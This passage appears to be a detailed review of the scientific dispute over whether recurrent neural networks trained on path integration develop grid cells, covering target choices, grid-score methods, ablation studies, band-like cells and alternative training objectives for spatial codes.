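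Surprisingly, the DoG did much worse than a DoS with nearly the same spectrum. One difference is that the activities of all the DoS cells sum to zero at every location, because each of the two softmaxes sums to one. With a balanced DoG, the activities sum to zero only away from the walls, because near a wall the arena cuts off part of the surround. This might matter in a small box, but the search did not isolate the cause.

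### The reply, and the complaint about tuning

Sorscher and colleagues posted a reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, in November 2022. Their opponents, Schaeffer and colleagues, quote and summarise it in a 2023 rejoinder. Sorscher and colleagues present the argument for their own view in a *Neuron* paper, which appeared online in October 2022 and in print in 2023.

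By this account, the reply describes the sweep as suggesting that "prior work involved non-transparent fine-tuning". Schaeffer and colleagues answer that this misreads them. They accept that deep learning requires tuning, but object that researchers chose an improbable target because it produces grids, then presented the grids as a natural result of learning to path-integrate.

The distinction is fair, but the 2022 paper also criticised tuning. It lists sensitivity to hyperparameters and seeds among its main findings and reports that the earlier papers did not mention the DoS. A defender could reasonably have read the paper as a charge of fine-tuning.

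The *Neuron* paper is more transparent than the rejoinder suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues correctly object that its highlights, summary and introduction omit the centre-surround target, but the "In brief" paragraph on the front page names both nonnegative firing and "center-surround outputs" as essential. Sorscher and colleagues call these "two simple biological constraints" in the discussion and give the DoS formula in the methods. It is still disputed whether the centre-surround target is a biological constraint. Nonnegative firing clearly is one, but the recordings of place cells do not show the surround.

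### Whether the theory had predicted the results

According to the rejoinder, the reply also claimed that the Fourier theory already contained the sweep's results. This is correct for some of them. The theory explains why an equal-height DoG fails and why the width of the target cells sets the grid spacing. The 2019 paper had also noted that multiple distinct modules do not emerge.

Agreement on these points helps the critics as much as the defenders. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if the theory correctly predicts that some targets will not produce grids, it also predicts that path integration alone will not produce them. They add that the theory concerns the Fourier structure of targets rather than path integration.

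The theory, however, gave no reason to expect that only one of the 1,086 runs inside the range it allows would succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that, in networks with the standard settings for hexagonal grids, replacing tanh with ReLU raised the scores for sixfold symmetry, as expected, but raised the scores for fourfold symmetry even more. The high-scoring maps included both square and hexagonal lattices in the same networks, although nonnegativity should favour only the hexagonal ones.

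Part of the explanation may be that the proof concerns one hidden unit, while the networks have thousands. To simplify the equations for many units, Sorscher and colleagues assume that the units' maps are all uncorrelated. They justify this as a change of variables that leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. But mixing several nonnegative maps can produce negative values, so the change does not preserve the penalty on negative activity. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that trained networks contain many units with the same spacing and phase, whose maps are strongly correlated.

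The theory is therefore a good guide to which targets can produce grids, but much less reliable at predicting whether a particular training run will.

### Whether Gaussian targets can give lattices

Gaussian targets matter to both sides because they are easier to defend as models of place cells. In the *Neuron* paper, Sorscher and colleagues report that broad targets without a surround produced square grids in all three architectures they tried. The sweep found no lattices with Gaussian targets. As the rejoinder describes it, the reply was that suitable settings do produce lattices for these targets, with code released to show this.

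Schaeffer and colleagues took that code apart. It did produce square lattices, but from a network resembling the one Banino and colleagues built in 2018, not the simple recurrent network in most of the defenders' work. The lattices appeared in a layer after the LSTM, where dropout silenced half the units at each step. Schaeffer and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time:

- With little or no dropout, the lattices disappeared and the network still tracked position well.
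- With a lower learning rate, meaning smaller weight changes at each training step, they also disappeared.
- They disappeared again when plain SGD replaced the Adam optimiser.
- The recurrent units, which do the path integration, had no lattices in any case.

The main text of the rejoinder reports that none of these changes affected path integration, but a caption in the appendix reports that a high learning rate improves performance. Both the text and the captions report that the dropout and optimiser settings that favour lattices do not improve accuracy.

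The *Neuron* paper's table of settings for its square-grid LSTM lists Adam and a learning rate of 0.01, but not dropout. The accompanying text describes the architecture as a replication of the 2018 one, which included dropout. A reader who rebuilt the network from the table alone could easily omit dropout, on which the result depends, according to the rejoinder.

Schaeffer and colleagues also returned to the simple recurrent network and tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm in steps of 2.5 cm. The theory predicts hexagonal lattices with ReLU units and square ones with tanh units, but neither kind of network developed lattices distinguishable from filtered noise. Schaeffer and colleagues cite independent work by Xu and colleagues (2022), whose networks also failed to develop lattices from Gaussian targets unless the researchers added another term to the objective.

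Gaussian targets can therefore give lattices, given a particular architecture, heavy dropout and a suitable training procedure. The 2022 paper's statement that lattices emerge only with DoS-like targets holds for the networks in the sweep, but not for every path integrator. The exception still gives little support to the original claim about grid cells, because these lattices were square and needed those extra conditions.

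### How narrow the range of widths is

The last dispute concerns networks that do have a DoS target. In their online summary, Schaeffer and colleagues say that a target width of 12 cm works well while 11 cm and 13 cm do not. This sensitivity is striking because widths in this range make almost no difference to how well the networks track position.

According to the rejoinder, the reply reported that grids are robust to the width but showed results only from 11 to 13 cm, whereas the original sweep had covered 8 to 20 cm. The only difference Schaeffer and colleagues could find in the published settings was network size. They had used 1,024 hidden units, and the defenders had used 4,096. They repeated the full sweep with 4,096 units and again found grids at some widths but not others.

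These reports are partly compatible, because larger networks may develop grids throughout the narrow band around 12 cm and still lose them elsewhere between 8 and 20 cm. If so, the broader claim of sensitivity holds for both sizes of network, but the extreme claim about 11 and 13 cm holds only for the smaller ones.

In the *Neuron* paper, however, Sorscher and colleagues report many regular hexagonal maps in their main network, which has 4,096 units and a target with a 20 cm centre and a 40 cm surround. So grids can appear at the upper end of the disputed range as well as near 12 cm. The simple form of the theory suggests they should appear in between, too. With a surround ratio of 2, widths from 8 to 20 cm put the strongest wavelength between about 52 and 131 cm, and all of these wavelengths fit inside the arena.

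Training length may also matter. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their networks for 20 times as long as those in the *Neuron* paper, and they use this to rule out the objection that their networks had not finished learning. But Sorscher and colleagues report that units with irregular maps develop late in training, after many regular grids have formed, so a much longer run could end with a different mixture of units. To settle the question, both groups would need to run the same code at every width, with several seeds, and measure the grids throughout training.

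### What the percentage means

The headline figure of about 10% depends on which settings the researchers sampled, so it is not the chance that path integration produces grid cells. Suppose half of all networks with a DoS target develop grids and no other networks do. If one in five networks in a sweep has a DoS target, 10% of the networks will develop grids. If four in five have one, 40% will, even though a network with a given target is just as likely to develop grids in either sweep.

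The systematic part of the search listed 7,680 combinations of settings with a DoS target and 1,024 with a Gaussian one, although not every listed combination necessarily ran. This imbalance supports the statement that the search favoured grids. It also means that the percentage has no natural interpretation, because there is no agreed way to decide how often each target, optimiser or width should appear.

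Evolution and development could have arrived at a setting that is rare in a sweep and kept it because it works, so its rarity there doesn't tell us how likely the brain is to use it. For this reason, Dorrell and Whittington call the need for fine-tuning "clearly not fatal". But a rare setting is a good explanation only if independent evidence shows that the brain uses it, and so far there is none for this target.

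The rarity of grid cells in the sweep does count against calling them "generic", and against using the networks to make predictions. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who was not involved in the study, told the McGovern Institute that networks have many parameters, so getting them to replicate a known result "is not as surprising". If nobody had yet discovered grid cells, a researcher training path integrators with ordinary targets would have had little reason to predict them.

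Thousands of networks in the sweep learned path integration without developing grids, so the task alone is not sufficient to produce them, whatever the exact percentage. The sweep also undermines the claim that path integration and nonnegative firing are together sufficient. ReLU networks cannot have negative activity, yet those with coordinate or Gaussian targets learned to track position without developing lattices. The first highlight of the *Neuron* paper adds only the nonnegativity condition, so it is too broad unless it also specifies the target.

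These counterexamples come from a fairly easy form of path integration. The paths were 20 to 40 steps long, the arena was a single small room, and the network was given its starting position. An animal must track its position over much longer journeys and larger areas, with a limited number of noisy neurons. A task with those demands might have fewer workable solutions, and the sweep cannot show whether grids would be among them.

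Dorrell and Whittington conclude from the wider literature that networks robustly learn grid cells when trained to path-integrate and encode position under biological constraints, chiefly that firing rates be nonnegative and low. They add that it is still unclear exactly which constraints are necessary, especially in standard recurrent networks.

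## How grid-like units are counted and whether the network uses them

The sweep, like most earlier studies, counted grid-like units with the grid score, a measure of sixfold symmetry in a rate map. The score can be high for a map that isn't a lattice, and it doesn't measure whether the network needs the unit to track position.

### Calculating a grid score

Sorscher and colleagues used the same procedure as Banino and colleagues:

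1. Make the unit's rate map, using bins 2 cm wide.
2. Shift a copy of the map by every possible displacement and correlate each shifted copy with the original. Plotting these correlations gives a second map, the autocorrelogram, which has a peak wherever a shift makes the firing fields line up with one another.
3. Cut out a circular region around the centre of the autocorrelogram, rotate it by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, and correlate each rotated copy with the unrotated one.
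4. Take the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees, and subtract the highest of the correlations at 30, 90 and 150 degrees.

The autocorrelogram of a hexagonal lattice has a central peak at zero shift and six peaks around it, one for each nearest neighbour. Rotating the autocorrelogram by 60 or 120 degrees moves each of the six peaks onto the original position of another, while rotating it by 30, 90 or 150 degrees moves them into the gaps between the original positions.

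Suppose a unit's correlations are 0.62 at 60 degrees and 0.55 at 120 degrees, and −0.20, −0.31 and −0.08 at 30, 90 and 150 degrees. Its grid score is the lower of the first two minus the highest of the other three, or 0.55 − (−0.08) = 0.63, which is below the sweep's main threshold of 0.8. A good match at one angle therefore can't make up for a poor match at another. Correlations lie between −1 and 1, so the highest possible score is 2.

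A map with only three firing fields can score as high as a full lattice if the fields sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Six shifts of equal length move one field onto another, two in opposite directions for each of the three pairs, and their directions are 60 degrees apart. The autocorrelogram therefore has six peaks around its centre, as it does for a lattice.

The ring of the autocorrelogram that contains the six peaks can be divided into 12 sectors of 30 degrees, each with a value of 1 if it contains a peak and 0 if it doesn't. The values alternate between 1 and 0 around the ring. Turning the ring by two or four sectors leaves the values unchanged, so their correlation with the original is 1. Turning it by an odd number of sectors swaps every 1 with a 0, so the correlation is −1. For a square lattice, the ring of nearest neighbours has only four peaks, 90 degrees apart.

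| Map | Correlation at 60° and 120° | Correlation at 30° and 150° | Correlation at 90° | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal lattice | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Three fields in a triangle | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Square lattice | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

Real maps give less extreme scores because their peaks have some width and the circular region covers more than one ring. But the confusion between three fields and a lattice comes from the method itself. Shifting a map north gives the same overlap with the original as shifting it south by the same distance, so every autocorrelogram looks the same after a half turn. A map with threefold symmetry therefore has an autocorrelogram with sixfold symmetry.

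More distant peaks would distinguish a lattice from three isolated fields, because only the lattice has them, but the usual arena has little room for such peaks. With a target 12 cm wide and a surround ratio of 2, the rows of a lattice are about 78 cm apart, so only about three rows fit into 2.2 metres. This helps to explain how some units in the sweep's Gaussian-target networks scored well with triangular maps that did not repeat.

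### Comparison with smoothed noise

The rate maps of trained networks are usually smooth, because neighbouring positions produce similar activity. Smooth random maps also have a few broad bumps, which sometimes form a rough triangle by chance. A grid score is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of smooth random maps for comparison.

Sorscher and colleagues made noise maps by adding waves with random amplitudes and leaving out all the high frequencies. The maps were 40 pixels across and the shortest waves were 16 pixels long, so no wave repeated more than two and a half times across a map. The distribution of grid scores for Banino and colleagues' units was indistinguishable from that for the noise maps. When Sorscher and colleagues plotted the 25 highest-scoring units beside recorded grid cells, the units looked much less regular.

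Banino and colleagues found that about 25% of units passed the threshold, but smooth maps with no connection to navigation should pass about as often, so this is weak evidence that the network learned grid cells. The units may still have been useful to the network, since an irregular map can carry information about position.

The result of a noise comparison depends on how smooth the noise is, because smoother maps have fewer and wider bumps. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tried many smoothing widths. For networks with ReLU units, they also set the noise's negative values to zero, as a ReLU does. Networks with Gaussian targets scored lower than the noise at almost every width. Networks with a 12 cm DoS target, the positive control, scored higher than the noise at most widths, especially among their top-scoring units. Since even networks trained with the best-known method for producing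 grids did not score higher than the noise at every width, a comparison at a single width could be misleading.

### Square lattices

The hexagonal grid score subtracts the highest of three unwanted correlations. For a square lattice, this is the correlation at 90 degrees, so the lattice can score lower than an irregular map. A researcher who looks only at hexagonal scores can't distinguish a network full of square lattices from one with no lattices. A separate square score, which treats 90 degrees as the expected match, can distinguish them.

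The omission affects the claim that nonnegative activity favours hexagons. In Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison, with three seeds for each kind of unit, ReLU networks had higher grid scores, but their square scores rose even more. A single unit can hardly score high on both, so the increases must come largely from different units. Nonnegativity therefore seems to have made both hexagonal and square lattices more common in these networks, which the hexagonal scores alone would not show.

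### Predicting recordings from the brain

Researchers can also judge a network by how well its units predict the activity of real neurons, without sorting the units by shape. *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* (Nayebi and colleagues, 2021) does this with recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex.

As Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) describe the method, linear regression fits each recorded neuron's rate map with a weighted sum of the network's rate maps. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual maps. Predicting one mouse's neurons from another's in the same way gives a ceiling. The best networks, trained with DoS targets, came close to 100% of that ceiling, and Nayebi and colleagues concluded that these networks were very good models of the entorhinal cortex.

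Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling, because such networks had few grid cells, only one lattice spacing and a target unlike real place cells. They suggested that the networks predicted well because their activity was high-dimensional, which gave the regression many different patterns to combine. They measured dimensionality with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σᵣ λᵣ)² / Σᵣ λᵣ²

Here λᵣ is the variance of the population's activity along its r-th principal component. If four components have equal variance, the ratio is 4²/4 = 4. If three components have variances of 9, 0.5 and 0.5, the ratio is 10²/81.5, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variance lies along one of them.

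Perfect grid cells show why dimensionality could matter so much. If each cell's map is the sum of three waves, every shifted copy is a mixture of the same six patterns, a sine and a cosine for each wave. A module of 1,000 such cells therefore gives the regression the same six patterns as a module of six. Irregular maps add new patterns, so they can improve the fit even if they have nothing to do with how the brain tracks position.

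Schaeffer and colleagues could not rerun the original analysis because its code was not public. They trained the same five architectures, with five seeds each, and compared the participation ratios, which measure the dimensionality of the networks' activity, with the published scores for predicting the mouse neurons. Architectures with higher-dimensional activity had scored better. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that this correlation was "not (yet) strong evidence", but predicted that researchers would find it in other species and senses.

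According to Schaeffer and colleagues, two independent groups soon found the same relationship between a network's dimensionality and how well it predicts brain activity. Elmoznino and Bonner found it with image-recognition networks and macaque visual cortex, and Tuckute and colleagues found it with audio networks and human brain scans. In all three cases, prediction improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the participation ratio, so each doubling of dimensionality added about the same amount.

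These correlations do not prove that high dimensionality causes the better predictions. The brain's own activity may be high-dimensional, in which case a more accurate model would be too. But Schaeffer and colleagues also cite Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), who tested regression directly by including the correct network among the candidates and found that the method was poor at identifying it.

Sorscher and colleagues ran a similar analysis on 778 entorhinal neurons from rats, with controls that make the scores easier to interpret. Perfect hexagonal grids at several spacings predicted the neurons' responses worst. Their own trained network and Banino and colleagues' network both predicted them almost as well as another rat's neurons did, although the Banino network's grid scores were no better than noise.

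They then built a population of random maps with the same average and the same correlations between locations as the recordings, but no other structure. These maps predicted the neurons' activity about as well as recordings from another rat did. A model can therefore reach the ceiling without grid cells, path integration or training.

Sorscher and colleagues conclude from these scores that their trained network reproduces the averages and correlations in entorhinal neurons' irregular maps, while hand-built attractor models do not. They say that these maps probably contain little other structure and that these statistics are similar in different animals. Their conclusion is narrower than saying the network works like the brain, but it is a real result, because the network, unlike the random maps, did not copy its statistics from the recordings. However, one of the article's highlights is that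 trained models "fit neural responses significantly better than hand-designed models", which a reader could easily take as evidence about mechanism. Random maps also fit better than perfect grids by this measure, even though the hand-built grid models have connections that resemble those in the brain.

### Removing units from a trained network

To test what grid-like units contribute, Sorscher and colleagues silenced either the units with the highest grid scores or those with the lowest in their trained ReLU network. They then measured the distance between the simulated animal's true position and the location represented by the most active output cell. Silencing the high-scoring units made tracking significantly worse, while silencing the low-scoring ones had little effect. They concluded that grid cells form the core of the path integrator, and that irregular units mainly help turn its estimate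 into place-cell activity.

Their analysis of the connections supports the same conclusion. They arranged the units on an imaginary sheet, with units that had similar lattice positions close together. The connections of any one unit showed little order, but the average over all units had an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, as in a hand-built attractor. When the simulated animal moved, the combined input from all the units pushed the pattern of activity across the sheet in the right direction. However, the network lacked the separate groups of units with shifted connections that hand-built models use to do this.

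Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion about similar networks. Dorrell and Whittington report that Schøyen et al. and Pettersen et al. found that standard recurrent networks learn band-like units, whose activity forms parallel stripes across the arena. These units seem to do the path integration, and the networks can track position without their grid-like units.

In *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*, Pettersen and colleagues (2024) trained a feedforward network and a recurrent network to preserve short distances between positions. The feedforward network received positions directly, while the recurrent network had to path-integrate. Both developed strongly grid-like units, but only the recurrent network also developed band-like ones. They then cut the velocity inputs to different subsets of the recurrent network's units and found that inputs to units with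 higher grid scores contributed less to path integration.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the units were disrupted. Silencing a unit removes its influence on the other recurrent units and its contribution to the output. It would therefore make the output less accurate even if grid-like units only passed on a position that other units had worked out. Cutting a unit's velocity input leaves its connections to the output in place, so it is a better test of where movement information enters. But it can miss units that help update position without receiving velocity directly.

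This does not explain why silencing the low-scoring units did so little harm in Sorscher and colleagues' network. If band-like units did the integrating there and were among those silenced, tracking should have suffered. The grid score was not designed to identify band-like units, so the ranking does not show which group contained them or whether the network had many. The two research teams also used different training objectives. Cutting velocity inputs and silencing units in the same network, with the band-like units labelled separately, would help settle the question.

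### How bands could do the work

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, offer an explanation for the ablation results. They sorted the units of a trained network by their rate maps, cut the connections between the resulting groups, and analysed the activity within each group. Velocity information went to the band-like units first. The band-like and grid-like units then updated the position together, and the grid-like units sent the updated position to the output.

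This arrangement splits two-dimensional movement into one-dimensional problems. If one group of band-like units has stripes that run north to south, those units only need to track how far the animal has moved east or west. They can do this with a ring attractor, in which a bump of activity travels around a ring of units and returns to its starting point each time the animal crosses one stripe spacing. A second group can do the same for another direction.

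Grid-like units can then combine the bands. A hexagonal lattice consists of three waves whose wavevectors sum to zero, so the positions of any two determine the position of the third. Two groups of bands with suitable directions are therefore enough to place the lattice. In Dorrell and Whittington's account, the grids appear because the training objective favours a single spatial frequency, and the network builds them from bands that have already performed the integration.

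In *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*, Chu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether bands are also more efficient. They built three attractor circuits by hand, one with only bands, one with only grids and one in which bands fed into grids. Each circuit tracked position from the same noisy velocity signals over paths of 1,200 steps. They repeated the comparison with 30 seeds, at total sizes of 225, 400, 625 and 900 neurons.

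The band-only circuit was accurate with 225 neurons. The grid-only circuit had errors roughly ten times as large at 225 and 400 neurons, and needed 900 to approach the accuracy of the 225-neuron band-only circuit. With 400 or more neurons, the combined circuit's accuracy was between those of the other two.

The difference comes from the number of neurons needed to cover a surface. A grid circuit must represent every combination of two coordinates, so doubling its resolution in each direction takes four times as many neurons, while doubling the resolution of a set of rings takes only twice as many. For example, 225 neurons could form a single 15-by-15 sheet or two rings of more than 100 neurons each. Chu and colleagues suggest that grid cells instead help to represent distances equally well in all directions, which two sets of bands at right angles do not.

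The simulation shows that bands are efficient in small circuits, but it doesn't show that trained networks develop them because they are efficient. That efficiency may matter less in the networks in the dispute, which often had 1,024 or 4,096 units, and in rodents, which have thousands of grid cells. The circuits were also hand-built, so the result depends on how well each design suits its size as well as on the shape of the firing patterns.

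### Evidence from animals

Experiments on animals suggest a larger role for grid cells. Besides the receptor-removal experiment, Dorrell and Whittington cite studies in which damage to the entorhinal cortex impaired path integration. They also cite work in which mice with genetic changes linked to Alzheimer's disease had disrupted grid cells and difficulty with path integration. People at genetic risk of the disease show disrupted grid coding long before they develop other symptoms.

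The receptor-removal experiment implicates grid cells more directly than the other findings, because it spared other spatial cells. Damage to the entorhinal cortex also destroys its other cells, and the genetic changes linked to Alzheimer's can affect much more than the grid code.

*Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025) reports that grid cells in mice followed the animals' movements during a task that relied on self-motion. Carboncopies' newsletter article *Dynamic Reference Frames in the Brain’s Internal Map*, which appears to describe the same study, says that the researchers recorded 5,746 entorhinal neurons and classified 931 as grid cells.

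According to the newsletter, the mice searched for a lever in darkness and then had to return home. Their homing errors grew in proportion to the length of their paths, as expected if they were adding up noisy estimates of their own movement. During the search, the grid cells fired at fixed places in the room. Once a mouse reached the lever, the whole pattern shifted, and the cells fired at particular distances and directions from the lever instead. The grid cells would behave this way if they were a path integrator that restarts at a new reference point, but also if they only received their position from such an integrator.

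The same ambiguity affects experiments that disrupt grid cells. An animal would lose its way whether it lost the cells that calculate its position or the cells that pass the result to the rest of the brain. The wiring provides better evidence that grid cells take part in the calculation. Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, showed that a hand-built attractor network could produce regular grids from velocity and heading alone, whereas earlier models needed frequent correction from external cues. The conjunctive-cell wiring of such models matches the connections estimated from real tissue.

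Dorrell and Whittington report that no study has found a trained network that updates its position with conjunctive grid cells. They conclude that the brain and standard trained networks seem to path-integrate by fundamentally different mechanisms, but leave open why. The difference may be smaller than it appears. The trained networks have a band stage, and Chu and colleagues note that Krupic and colleagues (2012) recorded band-like cells in and around the rat entorhinal cortex. Nobody has yet shown that those cells feed movement information to grid cells. Silencing them while leaving grid cells intact would test whether the brain has a similar band stage.

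## Grid cells from other objectives and constraints

A centre-surround target itself strongly favours grids, so several researchers have dropped it. They specify properties of the network's internal code instead of its output. Different positions should have different codes, each movement should change the code predictably, and activity should stay within biological limits. Grid cells that follow from these requirements would more plausibly reflect the task.

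### One matrix for each movement

Let g(x) be the list of all the units' activities when the animal is at x. *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position Coupled with Matrix Representation* (2018), by Ruiqi Gao and colleagues, treats this list as a vector and each movement as a matrix that multiplies it. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, turned the idea into a strict condition:

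g(x + Δx) = T(Δx)·g(x)

The matrix T depends on the movement Δx but not on the position x, so a step north must multiply the code by the same matrix everywhere.

This condition explains why the cells of a module share a lattice. Suppose a module has the same activity at two places, x and y. The same step from either place then leads to the same activity, so g(x + Δx) = g(y + Δx) for every Δx. Every other pair of places separated by the same distance and direction must therefore share the same activity too, so all the module's cells repeat over the same displacements. The argument works for any rule that computes the next activity from the current activity and the movement, whether or not the rule is a matrix.

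Differently rotated lattices would encode position better, as Dorrell and Whittington argue, but they would break this common update rule. Models that only encode position therefore have no constraint that keeps the lattices aligned.

Requiring the update to be a matrix has a further consequence. Two units can represent an angle θ as cos(nθ) and sin(nθ), where n is a whole number. Turning by Δθ rotates this pair of values, and the same 2-by-2 rotation matrix works from any starting angle. Dorrell and colleagues use representation theory, the mathematics of representing transformations by matrices, to show that all codes satisfying the condition combine such pairs. For position in two dimensions, the code is

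g(x) = a₀ + Σ [a_d·sin(k_d·x) + b_d·cos(k_d·x)]

where the sum runs over the waves d, k_d is a wavevector, a_d and b_d list how strongly each unit uses that wave, and a₀ is constant activity. Each wave needs a sine and a cosine, so N units can carry fewer than N/2 waves.

In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, the waves come from the spatial correlations of the target. Here there is no target, and the waves come from the update rule. This rule is stricter than path integration requires, since path integration also allows nonlinear updates. Dorrell and colleagues acknowledge that attractor networks seem to use a different kind of update.

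### From waves to hexagonal lattices

Most combinations of waves look nothing like a grid. To choose among them, Dorrell and colleagues minimise

Loss = ∬ exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²/2σ²) · χ(x, x′) · p(x)·p(x′) dx dx′

where χ(x, x′) = 1 − exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²)

The first factor is large when two positions have similar codes and almost zero when the codes are much further apart than σ. The factor χ is close to zero for positions closer together than ℓ, so the code does not have to separate places the animal doesn't need to tell apart. The last two factors, p(x) and p(x′), give more weight to places the animal visits often. In the main version, p is a Gaussian of width L. Activity must also be nonnegative, and each neuron's mean squared activity must equal 1.

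As with centre-surround targets, nonnegativity favours patterns with shallow troughs, because they need a smaller added constant, which uses up activity without distinguishing positions. Adding a harmonic, a wave whose frequency is a whole multiple of the first, can make the troughs shallower. The lowest value of cos θ is −1, while that of cos θ + ½·cos 2θ is −0.75. After rescaling to equal strength, these become −1.41 and −0.95. If the second wave has an unrelated frequency, as in cos θ + ½·cos(√2·θ), the troughs of the two waves eventually almost coincide, and their sum comes arbitrarily close to −1.5 before rescaling, which is lower than the single wave's −1.

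A cell can thus stay nonnegative easily if its frequencies form a lattice, which makes its rate map a lattice as well. A lattice of frequencies requires many waves, and the population can only represent a limited number. But all the cells in a module can use the same waves if their rate maps are shifted copies of each other, because shifting a wave only changes the mixture of its sine and cosine.

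The other factors in the loss select the hexagonal lattice. Waves much longer than L barely vary over the area the animal visits, and waves much shorter than ℓ separate places that do not need separating. Useful wavevectors therefore lie in a band, and a hexagonal lattice fits the most wavevectors into that band. Dorrell and colleagues support this step with heuristic arguments and numerical optimisation, not a proof.

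They also removed each requirement in turn, using a small periodic space. Without nonnegativity, the maps became irregular waves. Without the separation loss, they became random-looking patterns on top of a large constant. Without the matrix condition, cells had distinct but scattered firing fields. All three requirements are necessary in this model.

### Why several modules need a nonlinear loss

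Many models measure the quality of a code with a loss that is linear in similarity. A typical version, from Sengupta and colleagues (2018), maximises

Reward = ∬ [S(x, x′) − α] · [g(x)·g(x′)] · p(x)·p(x′) dx dx′

Here S measures how similar two positions are and falls with distance, while g(x)·g(x′) measures how similar their codes are. Pairs of positions with S above the threshold α should have similar codes, and pairs below it should have different ones. If every code has length 1, the squared distance between two codes is 2 − 2·g(x)·g(x′), so the reward for separating a distant pair grows in proportion to that squared distance, even after the two codes are easy to tell apart.

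Suppose one code gives two distant pairs of positions squared distances of 0 and 2, while another gives both pairs 0.9. If the pairs have equal weight, the first code scores better on the linear measure, with a total of 2 against 1.8, although it cannot distinguish the two positions in the first pair. With σ = 0.5, the exponential loss is 1 + exp(−4) = 1.02 for the first code and 2·exp(−1.8) = 0.33 for the second, so the second code, which distinguishes the positions in both pairs, scores better on the nonlinear loss.

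A single grid module resembles the first code because it represents places one lattice step apart identically and keeps the representations of other places far apart. A second module with a different spacing can separate the identical representations, but it uses some of the available activity and so reduces the other distances. Adding it is worthwhile only under the nonlinear loss.

The modules' spacings also have to be unrelated. In one dimension, if two modules have periods of 40 and 60 cm, their combined pattern repeats after 120 cm. With periods of 40 and 57 cm, the first exact repeat comes after 22.8 metres, although there are near-repeats sooner. Having several modules allows frequencies to be related within each module, which keeps each cell's firing rate nonnegative, and unrelated between modules, which delays the repeat in the population's activity. The best number of modules rises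 as σ shrinks or the number of neurons grows.

Dorrell and Whittington optimised nonnegative codes of fixed length under each combination of these choices. "Few neurons" means fewer neurons than positions to be distinguished.

| Loss | Path integration required? | Best code with few neurons | Best code with many neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | Place cells | Place cells |
| Linear | Yes | One grid module | Place cells |
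| Nonlinear | No | Place cells with several scattered fields | Place cells |
| Nonlinear | Yes | Several grid modules | Place cells |

With enough neurons, each position can have its own cell rather than being encoded by a combination of cells. When neurons are scarce, cells with scattered fields encode position best, but grid modules are best if the code must also support path integration. Dorrell and Whittington therefore call grid cells the most efficient path-integrating code for space, and reject the older view that they are the most efficient code for space overall.

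### Learning a code from shuffled movements

Dorrell and colleagues optimised the code directly, without training a recurrent network. Fiete's group, which had run the sweep of 11,000 networks, then trained one on similar principles. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, argue that a supervised network reproduces whatever statistics the researcher puts into its target. Their own network has no position output. Its update is

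g(t) = Norm(ReLU(W(v(t))·g(t−1)))

A small feedforward network turns the velocity v(t) into the recurrent weights W, so each movement again has its own matrix. Norm rescales the vector of all activities to length 1.

For each training step, Schaeffer and colleagues draw a sequence of velocities and shuffle it many times. Going east, east and north leads to the same place as going north, east and east, so all the shuffled paths end together, and many also cross on the way. The network should have the same state wherever two paths meet. In outline, the objective is

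Loss = λ₁·separation + λ₂·invariance + λ₃·capacity + λ₄·distance

where the λs set the relative weight of each term. The separation term penalises similar codes for different places, using the same exponential of code distance as Dorrell and colleagues. The invariance term penalises different codes for the same place. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the other two terms restrict activity to reduce the network's capacity and keep distances between codes in proportion to distances in space.

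Networks trained this way can develop several grid modules, and their codes still work well outside the training region. Supervised networks usually do poorly there because their targets do not extend beyond the arena. Training still uses position, since the loss depends on which states belong to the same place, but the researcher no longer chooses the format in which the network must output position.

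### Preserving distances

Another group of models requires the code to preserve short distances up to a constant scale s:

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s·‖Δx‖

This property is called conformal isometry. Pettersen and colleagues, whose feedforward network developed grids without path integration, used a loss of the form

Loss = α·E[exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2r²) · (‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖)²] + (1 − α)·C(g)

where E is an average over pairs of positions. The squared bracket penalises any mismatch between distance in space and distance between codes. The exponential restricts this comparison to pairs closer than roughly r, and α balances it against a capacity term C(g), which depends on the sum of the units' activities. Activity is nonnegative and has length 1.

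Dorrell and Whittington describe C(g) as a penalty on that sum, but the formula they print rewards a large one. For a code of fixed length, a penalty would favour strong activity in a few units, whereas the printed formula favours activity spread over many.

The distance term selects a band of frequencies, much as a centre-surround target does. For a pair of units with activities A·cos(kx) and A·sin(kx), the distance between the codes for two points separated by d is 2A·|sin(kd/2)|. For small d this is about A·k·d, so with limited activity A, a low frequency k makes the distance too small. If k is too high, points one wavelength apart have the same code even though they are still within the range r. The best frequency lies in between, and r sets the grid spacing.

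Gao and colleagues' 2021 model combines one matrix per movement, bounded activity, a linear readout of place-cell-like activity, and a term that makes s the same in every direction of movement. Dorrell and colleagues think this term strongly favours hexagons, because the hexagonal lattice is the most symmetric in two dimensions. Gao and colleagues obtained several modules only by dividing the matrices into blocks in advance. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) applies the distance condition to recurrent networks. Dorrell and Whittington report that a standard recurrent network with this condition and nonnegative activity of fixed length learns a single module.

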